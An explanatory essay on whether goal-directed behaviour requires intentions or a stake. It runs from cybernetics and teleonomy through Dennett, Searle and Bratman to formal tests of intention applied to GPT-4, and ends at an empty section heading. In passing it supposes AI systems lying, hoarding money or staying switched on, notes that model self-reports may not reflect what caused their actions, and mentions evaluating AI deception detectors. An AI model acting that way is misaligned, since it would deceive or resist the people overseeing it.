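# Whether competent goal-directed behaviour requires intentions or a stake in outcomes

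## What do "goal", "intention" and "stake" mean?

Philosophers, biologists, lawyers and computer scientists all describe some behaviour as goal-directed, but they disagree about what a thing must be like for its behaviour to count. A migrating bird, a chess program and a solicitor drafting a will all produce results that would almost never occur by chance. Whether they intend those results, and whether the results matter to them, are further questions. These questions have become practical for machines because companies now use software for tasks that employees used to do.

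The dispute depends on four concepts. Competence, or capability, is the ability to bring about a result reliably across varied conditions. Goal-directed behaviour is organised around an outcome, so that it adjusts to obstacles in ways that favour that outcome. An intention is a commitment to an aim or plan that guides further reasoning and rules out conflicting options. A system has a stake in an outcome if the outcome can leave the system itself better or worse off.

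A parcel delivery shows how goals, intentions and stakes differ. In January a woman's boiler breaks down and she orders a new pump. At the depot, a sorting machine scans the label and steers the box towards the chute for her district. Like a thermostat, the machine has a sensor, a fixed target and a mechanism for correcting errors, in this case when the box slides off line. The delivery company's language model agent, which handles problem orders, finds that the address lacks a flat number, writes to the woman for it and moves the delivery to the afternoon. A courier on an hourly wage drives the box across town. The woman waits at home with a baby and no heating.

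### What a language model agent is

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them. Developers first train the network to predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, while an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. This pre-training takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The finished model takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, developers add tools, such as a web browser or an order database, and code to run them. The model writes a request to use a tool, the code carries out the request and returns the result, and the model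 writes its next request, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, therefore settled on the short definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model picks the next step, from workflows, in which programmers set the sequence of steps beforehand.

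### Competence, goals and intentions

Having a goal is different from being able to achieve it. The sorting machine, the agent and the courier are each good at moving the box part of the way to the door. The woman is hardly competent, since she could not get into the depot, but she checks the tracking page, telephones the company and tapes a note over her broken doorbell, all directed at the parcel's arrival. The courier on his day off keeps his skill, though nothing he does is aimed at any parcel. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) counts this difference among the basic problems for anyone trying to detect goals in AI systems.

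A machine can be competent without having a goal. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives the example of a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic reliably but has no states that it continually seeks or maintains. For Dung, a system is goal-directed in a minimal sense if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when disturbed. Bacteria and chess programs are goal-directed in this sense. Dung takes the word "aims" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a goal when attributing one to it helps predict its behaviour. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance.

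The natural test of goal-directedness is to put an obstacle in the system's way and see how it responds. If someone pushes a box sideways on the belt, the sorting machine pushes it back, but if someone blocks the chute, the machine keeps feeding boxes into the pile. The language model agent has more options. If the woman does not answer the message, it can look for a telephone number or ask the depot to hold the box. Goal-directedness therefore seems to come in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat it as one of several graded capacities that make up agency, including planning and learning. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts when dust gathers has them to a modest degree, and a language model agent has them to a greater degree.

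Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, also observe that the goals of present AI agents mostly come from the people operating them. For example, a passenger chooses the destination and the self-driving car works out the route. This is a derived goal, one that a system has only because a designer or user gave it. A person need not set the task directly, though. Willison left the words "set by a user" out of the definition because one model may now set the task for another.

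The courier's driving is goal-directed too, but he also has an intention. Explanations of the difference usually start from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises his view that a desire concerns a state an agent may prefer, while an intention is a commitment to a course of action, and this commitment limits what the agent goes on to consider. Once the courier has decided to reach the woman's street by three, he does not reconsider at every junction. He turns down a collection on the far side of town because it would clash, and he starts thinking about where to park.

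The woman wants the pump far more than he does, but she does not intend to deliver it, because delivering it is not up to her. She does intend to stay in until it comes, which rules out a trip to the shops. There is no need to attribute intentions to the sorting machine. The language model agent is a harder case. It may write down a plan to deliver after two o'clock and follow it through twenty further steps, but whether this amounts to a commitment depends on which theory of intention one accepts.

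The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about something. Intentions are one of many states with this power, along with beliefs, hopes and fears, but they have a distinctive role in bringing about action. Writers on AI often use "intentionality" to mean something like intention. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, explains it as a "behavioral profile characterized by purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment, and coherence". Dung uses it to mean the ability to act for reasons.

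### Stakes and sanctions

The legal philosopher Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, held that a person has a stake in something when they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He admitted that this definition is strictly circular, because nobody could know what gaining and losing are without already knowing what it is to have an interest. He kept it because the word "stake", which first meant the sum a gambler puts at risk, brings out the link between interests and risks.

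Feinberg's examples show more clearly than his definition that wanting an outcome is different from having a stake in it. Football fans may long for their team to win, but few have a stake in the result unless they have bet on the match. They are disappointed if the team loses, but Feinberg did not count this as a personal loss. People also have a stake in their own health even if they do not care about it. Still, Feinberg thought that a deep and stable want, such as one that leads someone to spend years writing a book, can itself create a stake in the book's completion.

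The woman has a stake in the parcel, since without the pump the house stays cold. Whether the courier has one depends on how the company treats him. If it pays him by the hour and never traces lost boxes, he has no stake in this delivery, although he still has a stake in many other things, such as his wages, his driving licence and his health. Most people would say that the sorting machine, by contrast, has no stake in anything. If it jams and the depot scraps it, the depot bears the loss.

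DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, puts present AI agents in much the same position. They have no career or professional standing to protect, and prison cannot deter them. This is a point about institutions and takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious, so it leaves open whether things could go well or badly for an agent in some other way. But it does help distinguish predicting a consequence from bearing one. The delivery agent may accurately forecast that a missed delivery will leave the house without heat until Monday, but it is the woman and the baby who will get cold.

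A sanction is a penalty imposed on an agent for its conduct, such as a fine or dismissal. Sanctions work on people because they already have stakes in other things, such as their pay. If the company starts to dock the courier's pay for lost boxes, he acquires a stake in this box. But an agent can have a stake without being open to sanction. The baby upstairs has a great deal at stake in the heating, yet nobody could sanction a baby.

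The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that AI agents could be open to sanction without having a stake of their own. In *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), they argue that a penalty needs only to impede an agent's goal. If breaking the law hinders that goal more than it helps, a competent agent will keep the law, conscious or not. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, that would hold the money and computing power the AIs need, so that a court could take some of it away. DeBardeleben, by contrast, denies that correcting a model after an accident is a sanction, because the correction alters a piece of equipment, while a sanction changes the future of the person who acted. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because DeBardeleben describes how organisations deploy agents now, and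 Arbel and colleagues describe a legal arrangement that does not yet exist.

| | Competent at its part of the delivery | Goal-directed behaviour | Intention | Stake in this parcel | Stake in anything | Open to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting machine | Yes | Minimal | No | No | No | No |
| Language model agent | Yes | Yes, with a derived goal | Disputed | None that is obvious | Disputed | Not at present |
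| Courier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if his pay or job depends on it | Yes | Yes |
| Woman | Hardly | Yes | To stay in | Yes | Yes | Not over this delivery |

The columns for intention and for having a stake are almost the same, since the two adults have both and the sorting machine has neither. That may be part of why people conflate the two. The baby has a stake without intentions, since it has much to lose but no plans. It is hard to find an agreed example of the reverse, something that forms intentions but has no stake in anything, and much of the argument about AI agents is over whether they are the first.

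### Five inferences

People who argue about such systems often move from one notion to another without noticing. Five of these moves are common. Each is a separate claim, so a person could accept any one and reject the other four.

1. Competence shows a goal. If a system reliably gets parcels to the right doors, then getting them there is what it is after. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, makes a strong version of this claim about long tasks with many steps. To imagine an AI succeeding at those without its having more wants is, on this view, to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". The post uses "want" in a behavioural sense, for a system that brings about an outcome from many starting points and past many obstacles, which is close to the definition of goal-directed behaviour. One commenter still objected that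 the capability does not imply the wants.

2. A goal requires an intention. Nothing pursues an outcome unless it has committed itself to that outcome. Anyone who accepts this must either credit the sorting machine with intentions or deny that it has a goal. *Defining AI Agents* comes near to building the claim into its vocabulary, because it lists intentionality, in the sense of purpose and volition, as a component of goal-directed behaviour.

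3. A goal requires a stake. On this view the sorting machine and the agent merely carry out the company's goal, and only something that can fare well or badly has goals of its own. Living things make the idea attractive. Even bacteria avoid what harms them, as Dung notes, and so what they pursue is bound up with keeping themselves intact. The claim goes further than this observation, since it denies a goal to anything that has no stake.

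4. No stake means no danger. A system that gains nothing by lying, hoarding money or staying switched on will have no reason to do any of these. Some people draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise, and worry that no threat can restrain a system with nothing to lose.

5. No stake means humans are accountable. To be accountable is to be the party who must explain, make good or be sanctioned for what was done. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition *No One to Blame* (2026) adopts, describes a relationship in which an actor has to justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. If consequences mean nothing to the delivery agent, the thought goes, some person must take its place. Willison quotes an IBM training slide from 1979, "A computer can never be held accountable", which concludes that a computer must never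 make a management decision. In the same passage Willison denies that AI agents can form goals and intentions of their own, which is a different ground for the same conclusion. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from yet another. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and Keshet holds that a language model's words are about things only in this borrowed way and commit the model to nothing. Responsibility therefore stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Other philosophers doubt that a suitable person always exists, and call a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of blame a responsibility gap.

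## Can something pursue a goal without intending anything?

Many philosophers and biologists have thought that something can pursue a goal without intending anything, and they usually cite organisms too simple to have intentions. A bacterium such as *E. coli* can find its way to a grain of sugar dissolving in water. It swims roughly straight for a second or so, tumbles on the spot, then sets off again in a random direction. While it swims, its receptors detect whether the sugar concentration is higher than it was a few seconds earlier. If it is, the cell swims for longer before tumbling again. The bacterium therefore swims for longer when heading towards the sugar than when heading away, and gradually gets closer to it.

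If an experimenter moves the sugar, the bacterium drifts to the new spot. But it has no plan, and nothing in it resembles the courier's commitment to reaching the woman's street by three. Anyone who says it pursues the sugar has to explain what pursuit without intention consists of.

### Purpose as feedback

One influential explanation grew out of a wartime attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper, written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, that was central to founding cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

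In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose without looking inside the thing that has it, considering only how an object and its surroundings affect each other. They proposed that behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism qualifies, and they called its purpose intrinsic. They excluded a roulette wheel because it is designed to be random, a clock because its orderly motion leads to no final condition, and a gun because it can be fired at nothing in particular.

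Unlike the gun, the torpedo corrects itself by negative feedback. Suppose it has an underwater microphone on each side and steers by the noise of a ship's propellers. If the noise is louder on the left, the torpedo is pointing too far to the right, so the rudder turns it left. As it turns, the difference between the microphones shrinks, and so does the correction, until the torpedo points at the ship. When the ship turns, the difference returns and the torpedo turns too. The feedback is negative because any error, meaning a gap between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship, causes a change that reduces it.

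If the rudder overreacts, the torpedo swings past the ship, picks up a stronger signal from the other side, and misses in ever wider zigzags. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, which would mean that people and torpedoes reach their targets in a similar way.

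They also separated systems that predict from systems that only follow. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. The bacterium, like the amoeba, only follows. It fits their account imperfectly, because the torpedo's error signal reflects how far off course it is, whereas the bacterium registers only whether conditions are improving. Still, signals from the sugar correct its swimming, so on this account it has a purpose.

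The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. The 1943 paper had defined behaviour as any change in an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a motionless object, such as a boulder in a stream, then "behaves" whenever things move around it. Requiring feedback excludes the boulder, but not simple devices such as the flush toilet, which *The Things We Do* uses to introduce feedback control. A toilet refills to a set level and stops, but few people would say that it pursues a full tank. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless machine without tacitly bringing in the purposes of the people who use it.

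His other main objection was that people and animals often seek things that do not exist. If purposeful behaviour required signals from the goal, this would be impossible. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up, and concludes that feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness. A defender could reply that the salmon would correct its course if the stream were there, just as a torpedo in an empty sea would turn if a ship appeared. But this reply defines goal-directedness by what a system is disposed to do rather than what it does, and a system has many dispositions. The torpedo, for example, would also turn towards a noisy buoy.

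In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's many objections and continued to judge purpose by behaviour. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, they imagined a car chasing a man, driven by either a person or a mechanism, and saw no reason to analyse the two chases differently. Taylor answered by defining purposive behaviour as behaviour that arises from a desire and a belief, either of which may be unconscious. This definition accounts for the missing stream, since anyone can want something that does not exist. It also excludes the torpedo and, unless cells have beliefs, the bacterium.

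### One end, many routes

The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel also held that goal-directedness depends on how a system works, but they looked for a more general pattern than steering. Okasha explains their view through two properties, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence is the ability to stay on course despite interference by making compensating changes. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. The kidneys release more water after a long drink and hold it back after heavy sweating.

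The bacterium has both properties. It can start anywhere in the dish, it almost never takes the same path twice, and it recovers if a current sweeps it away. A marble in a bowl seems to have them too. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, and it rolls back after a push. Nagel did not want to say that the marble has a goal, so he borrowed a further condition from Sommerhoff. Roughly, the part of the system that makes the correction must be able to vary independently of whatever disturbs the system. The marble fails this condition because its displacement determines the force that brings it back. The bacterium meets it because the link between sugar and tumbling depends on cellular machinery that could have been different. For example, a mutant without the right receptor swims through the same sugar without heading toward higher concentrations.

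Okasha finds this condition obscure and doubts that any version of the approach has succeeded. Even if the condition excludes the marble, it doesn't settle which of a behaviour's many results is the goal. *E. coli* will climb a gradient of certain sugar-like molecules that it cannot digest, so its goal could be food or just more of whatever activates the receptor. The philosopher Larry Wright raised a similar question about plankton that rise and sink daily. He took the goal to be steady light, because the plankton respond to artificial lamps, and the function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha suggests that the benefit is probably something like avoiding predators instead, but agrees that a behaviour's goal and its function can differ.

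People are also a difficult case. They drop projects, change their minds and give up after one failure, yet much of what they do has a goal. Okasha suspects that theorists count human action as goal-directed because the person has the goal in mind, not because the action looks especially persistent. If that is right, a definition based on observable behaviour cannot cover every case of goal-directedness.

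### Programs and representations

Biologists needed a way to talk about what behaviour is for without implying that future events cause present ones or that evolution has a plan. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy" for the apparent purposefulness of living things, to separate it from the older and more suspect "teleology". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used the word more narrowly, for processes that owe their goal-directedness to a program. By "program" he mainly meant instructions that natural selection had built up in the genes.

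The program exists before the behaviour starts, so nothing has to act backwards in time. It also explains how a salmon can head for a stream that has dried up, because the salmon can carry instructions for getting there whether or not the stream still exists. Mayr accepted that feedback makes such behaviour more precise but denied that it makes the behaviour goal-directed. He kept a separate category, purposive behaviour, for animals that mentally represent their goal. One of his examples of goal-directed behaviour was a bacterium moving towards oxygen, and he would presumably have said the same of one moving towards sugar.

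Nagel objected that the knee reflex also runs on a program but is not directed at a goal. Later work in genetics has raised another problem for the idea of a program. Okasha notes that which genes are active often depends on the environment, so it is misleading to describe the genome as a fixed set of instructions that starts and steers everything an organism does. He would replace the program with an inner representation of the goal, which need not be conscious. A system might, for example, store a target state, compare its present state with that target, and act to reduce the difference. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests for something similar in AI systems, to distinguish mechanisms that really store a goal from behaviour that only looks goal-directed.

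The bacterium less clearly qualifies under this version. The cell stores a short chemical record of how much sugar there was a moment ago, and it is not obvious that anything in that record represents the sugar-rich place where the cell will end up. Okasha thinks that if no inner feature unites all the supposed cases, people may be projecting goal-directedness onto nature because certain processes remind them of an agent with an aim.

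### Behaviour that occurs because of its results

Wright looked for the difference in a behaviour's history. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, traces the idea to Charles Taylor, who is not the Taylor who criticised cybernetics, and gives the formula that the two men shared. A behaviour B occurs for the sake of a result G if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

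The marble meets the first condition, because rolling tends to take it to the bottom of the bowl. It doesn't meet the second, because gravity makes it roll and it would roll the same way if the bowl had no bottom.

Natural selection shows how the second condition can hold without an intention. Suppose that some ancient bacteria happened to delay tumbling when sugar was increasing. They reached more food than their neighbours and divided more often, and their descendants inherited the mechanism. Today's bacterium swims as it does because swimming that way tended to get its ancestors fed, so the explanation doesn't require the sugar ahead of it to affect the past. Under the formula, the behaviour is for the sake of food, and swimming towards lookalike molecules that the cell cannot digest is a mistake, because doing so did not feed any ancestor.

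The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a well-known counterexample, in which a gas hose leaks and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. The case fits Wright's formula, since the leak tends to poison people and continues because it does, but nobody would say that the hose leaks in order to poison them. *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) adds that the formula fails for impossible goals. A man who works for years on a perpetual motion machine has a goal, although nothing he does tends to bring it about. The article also denies that intentional human action fits the formula at all, since people often act because they expect a result, even if no such action has ever produced it. So Wright's account may work better for bacteria than for people, although he meant it to cover both people and animals.

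One way to exclude the hose is to accept only certain kinds of history. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in accepting natural selection and learning from feedback. Training a neural network is learning from feedback, because it preserves the connection strengths that lead to good results and changes the others. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned in this way to sort pictures into a thousand categories. It labels a photograph "panda" because similar responses to similar pictures scored well in training.

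Butlin denies that this gives AlexNet a goal. It gives the network's features a function, in the way that a heart has the function of pumping blood, but hearts do not pursue anything. In AlexNet's training, the label it gave one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could never learn to do one thing for the sake of a later one. A program known as DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, was in a different position. Each move changed what appeared on the screen next, and the only reward was a change in the score. DQN learned by estimating how much reward would follow from each move and then correcting the estimate by this amount:

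R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the current estimate for making move a in situation s, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the situation that follows. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that a move earns no points but leads to a position with an estimated value of 10, that the old estimate for the move was 4, and that γ is 0.9. The formula gives 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 4 = 5, so the program raises its estimate. As it plays more games, it also raises its estimates for the earlier moves that made a high score possible. The program comes to choose moves because of what they lead to, and for Butlin this is what it takes to have a goal.

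On this view, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word of existing text has no goal. It can write whole essays, but during training its words never affected what it had to respond to next. Reinforcement learning could give a language model agent a goal if developers reward it for finishing long tasks in which each step affects the next. A single bacterium probably has no goal either, because its responses were fixed by evolution, not learned from reward. Butlin would count it in favour of his proposal if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not.

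Any account that relies on history has the odd implication that a molecule-for-molecule copy of *E. coli*, assembled by chance, would have no goal because it had no ancestors. The copy would still climb the gradient exactly as the original does. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a human replica that forms by accident in a swamp, and Butlin accepts that the replica would not be an agent at first. He also denies agency to a network that learns to copy DQN's moves from examples, even if it plays identically. These conclusions may seem reasonable to someone interested in a system's origins, but they do little to help predict its behaviour.

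### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett began by distinguishing three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a scientist would work out the bacterium's movements from its chemistry. From the design stance, she would assume that its parts do what they are for, and so predict that a rise in sugar will delay the next tumble. From the intentional stance, she would treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. She would reason that it wants sugar and that there is more sugar to the left, so it will end up on the left.

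The intentional stance is most useful when the other two are impractical. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its circuits, or even from its code, but a good player can often predict it by asking what the best move is. For Dennett, having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being predictable in this way. He thought the patterns in behaviour that the stance picks out are real, so goals are not mere fictions. On his view, having goals is also a matter of degree. Talk of what a thermostat wants adds nothing to knowing what it is for, and talk of what the bacterium wants adds only a little. Researchers have since based numerical measures of goal-directedness on this idea.

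Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" describes systems that do something well without understanding what they are doing. Ants and termites, for example, run elaborate colonies on instinct. Behaviour can also have good reasons that nobody has ever represented. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, and the reason is that it will then get all the food. The chick does not know this, and natural selection favoured chicks that behaved this way without representing the reason either. Likewise, for billions of years before any biologist worked it out, there was a reason for bacteria to delay tumbling when sugar levels were rising. Reasons like these differ from the ones Elizabeth Anscombe associated with intention, which an agent can give when asked why they acted.

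The jumping spider *Portia* shows how the stance can mislead. It makes long detours to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and it appears to study the ground before it sets off. An observer who credits it with a plan will predict its route quite well, but the explanation will be wrong, because experiments that Okasha describes found that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. We could easily predict its behaviour by treating it as an intelligent speaker, yet most people feel that it understands nothing. Dennett can answer that such a table could never exist, but this does not explain why its existence would matter if behaviour were all that counted.

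### Real, derived and "as if"

John Searle thought Dennett had lost sight of the difference between having a mind and behaving as if one had. A thirsty woman wants water, and her desire is about water whatever anyone else thinks. The sentence "I am thirsty" is about thirst only because English speakers use it that way, so its intentionality, or aboutness, is derived. Calling a dry lawn thirsty is a figure of speech. Searle said the lawn has only "as if" intentionality, which he did not consider a kind of intentionality at all. He warned that if behaving as if one had a mind were enough for having one, everything would have a mind, because even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to find the easiest way to the bottom.

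For Searle, the bacterium, like the lawn, is not conscious, so it does not literally want sugar, however useful it may be to say that it does. The settings a crew enters into a torpedo have derived aboutness, but the torpedo does not want to hit the ship.

Dennett replied by imagining a man who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century, so he has himself frozen and builds a robot to look after his capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots for hundreds of years, in circumstances the man could not foresee. Searle would call all its goals derived, because the robot has them only for the man's sake. But evolutionary biologists describe human bodies in much the same way, as machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are derived, then human purposes are also derived, from evolution.

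This does not quite answer Searle, because a sentence gets its meaning from people who mean something by it, whereas natural selection has no meaning to pass on. But Dennett's story does show that a purpose can come from outside a system and still be the system's own, unless people have no purposes of their own either. So the fact that a user gave a language model agent its task does not by itself prove that the agent has no goal.

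In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) argues that cybernetics and teleonomy both failed because they modelled living things on artefacts, whereas a goal has to originate in the agent it belongs to. He describes agents as systems that pursue a particular way of life, and holds that an artefact has a function only because it contributes to some agent's goal. On this view, the bacterium presumably has goals and the torpedo serves those of the navy that fired it, although both steer by feedback. Hans Jonas had earlier criticised cybernetics on related grounds, starting from a living thing's need to keep itself alive. Neither has to suppose that the bacterium intends anything in order to distinguish it from the torpedo, which has no life of its own.

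## What would a machine need in order to have intentions?

Philosophers have offered different explanations for why a courier can intend to reach a street by three o'clock while a bacterium intends nothing. These appeal to the reasons an agent can give, the causes of its behaviour, or the plans it commits itself to. A machine could satisfy one of these accounts but not another.

### Reasons, causes and plans

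Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to "why?" describes the same movement in terms of a further aim. His arm also throws an odd shadow on the rocks behind him. If someone asks why he is making the shadow and he says he hadn't noticed it, the question does not apply, and he is not making the shadow intentionally.

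A language model agent will give a reason for almost anything it has done, so it passes an easy version of this test. But Anscombe's man knows what he is doing without observing himself, whereas a model's explanation may be plausible text unconnected to what produced the action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models' reports about themselves are weak evidence.

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason someone acts on must also cause the action. Suppose a programmer deletes a large file, wanting both to free disk space and to annoy a colleague. She believes the deletion will do both, so either desire would make sense of it, but she may have acted on only one. For Davidson, she acted on whichever desire, together with the matching belief, caused her to delete the file. On this view, a machine with intentions would need states that represent how things are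 and states that set an aim, and these states would have to cause its behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs and desires in much this way and finds good reasons to credit many AI systems with both.

Davidson later saw that an action is not intentional merely because a desire and a belief caused it. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The desire and belief cause the fall, but the climber does not drop the man intentionally. Davidson concluded that the desire and belief have to cause the action in the right way, and he despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

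Desires and beliefs also leave some choices open. If two roads to the woman's street are equally quick, the courier doesn't want to take one more than the other, but he still has to pick one and stop thinking about it. Michael Bratman built his account of intention around settling such choices. People cannot weigh everything at the moment of action, and they need to know what they will do later so that they can plan other things around it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the roles he gave to intentions. An agent that intends an end has to find a way to achieve it, rules out options that conflict with it, and keeps track of whether its attempts are succeeding. Bratman added that agents tend not to reconsider their intentions without a new reason.

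Computer scientists have tried to build the roles Bratman assigns to intentions into software. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalised intention as "choice with commitment", and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* traces Bratman's influence on belief-desire-intention systems, which are programs that keep an explicit record of the plans they have adopted. If playing these roles were enough for intending, some machines would have had simple intentions for decades. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say what else is needed, perhaps an understanding of what the plan is about.

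### Intending and foreseeing

Bratman used two imaginary pilots to show that people do not intend everything they knowingly bring about. Both want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, so that the children's deaths will demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door, and he has decided with regret to go ahead. Both pilots expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends it.

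The roles of intention explain why. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they will be in class. He must also rule out any other operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school first. If the children survive the raid, he has failed and may try again. Strategic Bomber has none of these problems. He does not need to find out when the children will be in class, and if someone evacuates them before he arrives, he will be relieved and bomb the factory as planned.

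Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned a similar distinction into a formal definition for machines. An agent intends to cause an outcome o with its action a if guaranteeing that some other action a′ also caused o would make a′ "just as good for the agent". Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends the growth. For a single outcome, the condition is:

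value of a ≤ value of a′, if a′ also caused o

Suppose, for example, that each of the two pilots gives a value of 10 to the military gain, −3 to the children's deaths and −1 to the risk of flying. Flying the mission is then worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 to either pilot, while staying at base is worth 0.

If the factory would blow up without Strategic Bomber's attack, the explosion would still kill the children, so staying at base would be worth 10 − 3 = 7. That is more than the 6 he gets from flying, so he intends to destroy the factory. If instead the children would die without his attack but the factory would be left standing, staying would be worth −3. He would still have reason to fly, so he does not intend the deaths. For Terror Bomber, the deaths themselves demoralise the enemy. If the children would die without his attack, staying would be worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is again more than 6, so he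 does intend the deaths, although he dislikes them exactly as much as Strategic Bomber does.

Ward and his co-authors refined the definition to handle harder cases. Someone may give to charity partly to help, partly to impress friends and partly for the tax deduction, though none of these reasons would have been enough alone. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if they happened anyway, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it. The charity's newsletter, which the donor also receives, is not in the set. What an agent intends also depends on what it believes. In an example from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Because Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, he did not intend to kill his uncle with the car, even though he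 wanted him dead.

### Testing a model's intentions from outside

Nobody can directly observe the values a language model gives to outcomes, so Ward and colleagues also proposed a behavioural version of their definition of intention. An observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system changes what it does. They proved that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best available policy and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

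They tried this on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. On the behavioural definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about long yellow fruit and stopped when the user said the word. If the user said "apple", it kept hinting.

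In a third test, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. The extra sentence may instead have changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against being harmless. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same problem more generally. Changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and a model may also treat a description of a new situation as an instruction to play a role. An experimenter who tries to change one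 fact may therefore change the model's goal as well.

The behavioural test is also easy to pass. If any change in output counts, even the sorting machine at the depot counts as intending to keep boxes in line, since it stops pushing once a box is straight. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it fits better the more a system resembles a rational agent. They define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. Their definition can identify what an agent is trying to achieve at the moment, but we have to watch the agent over many steps to see whether it has committed to a plan.

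### An agent repairs a program

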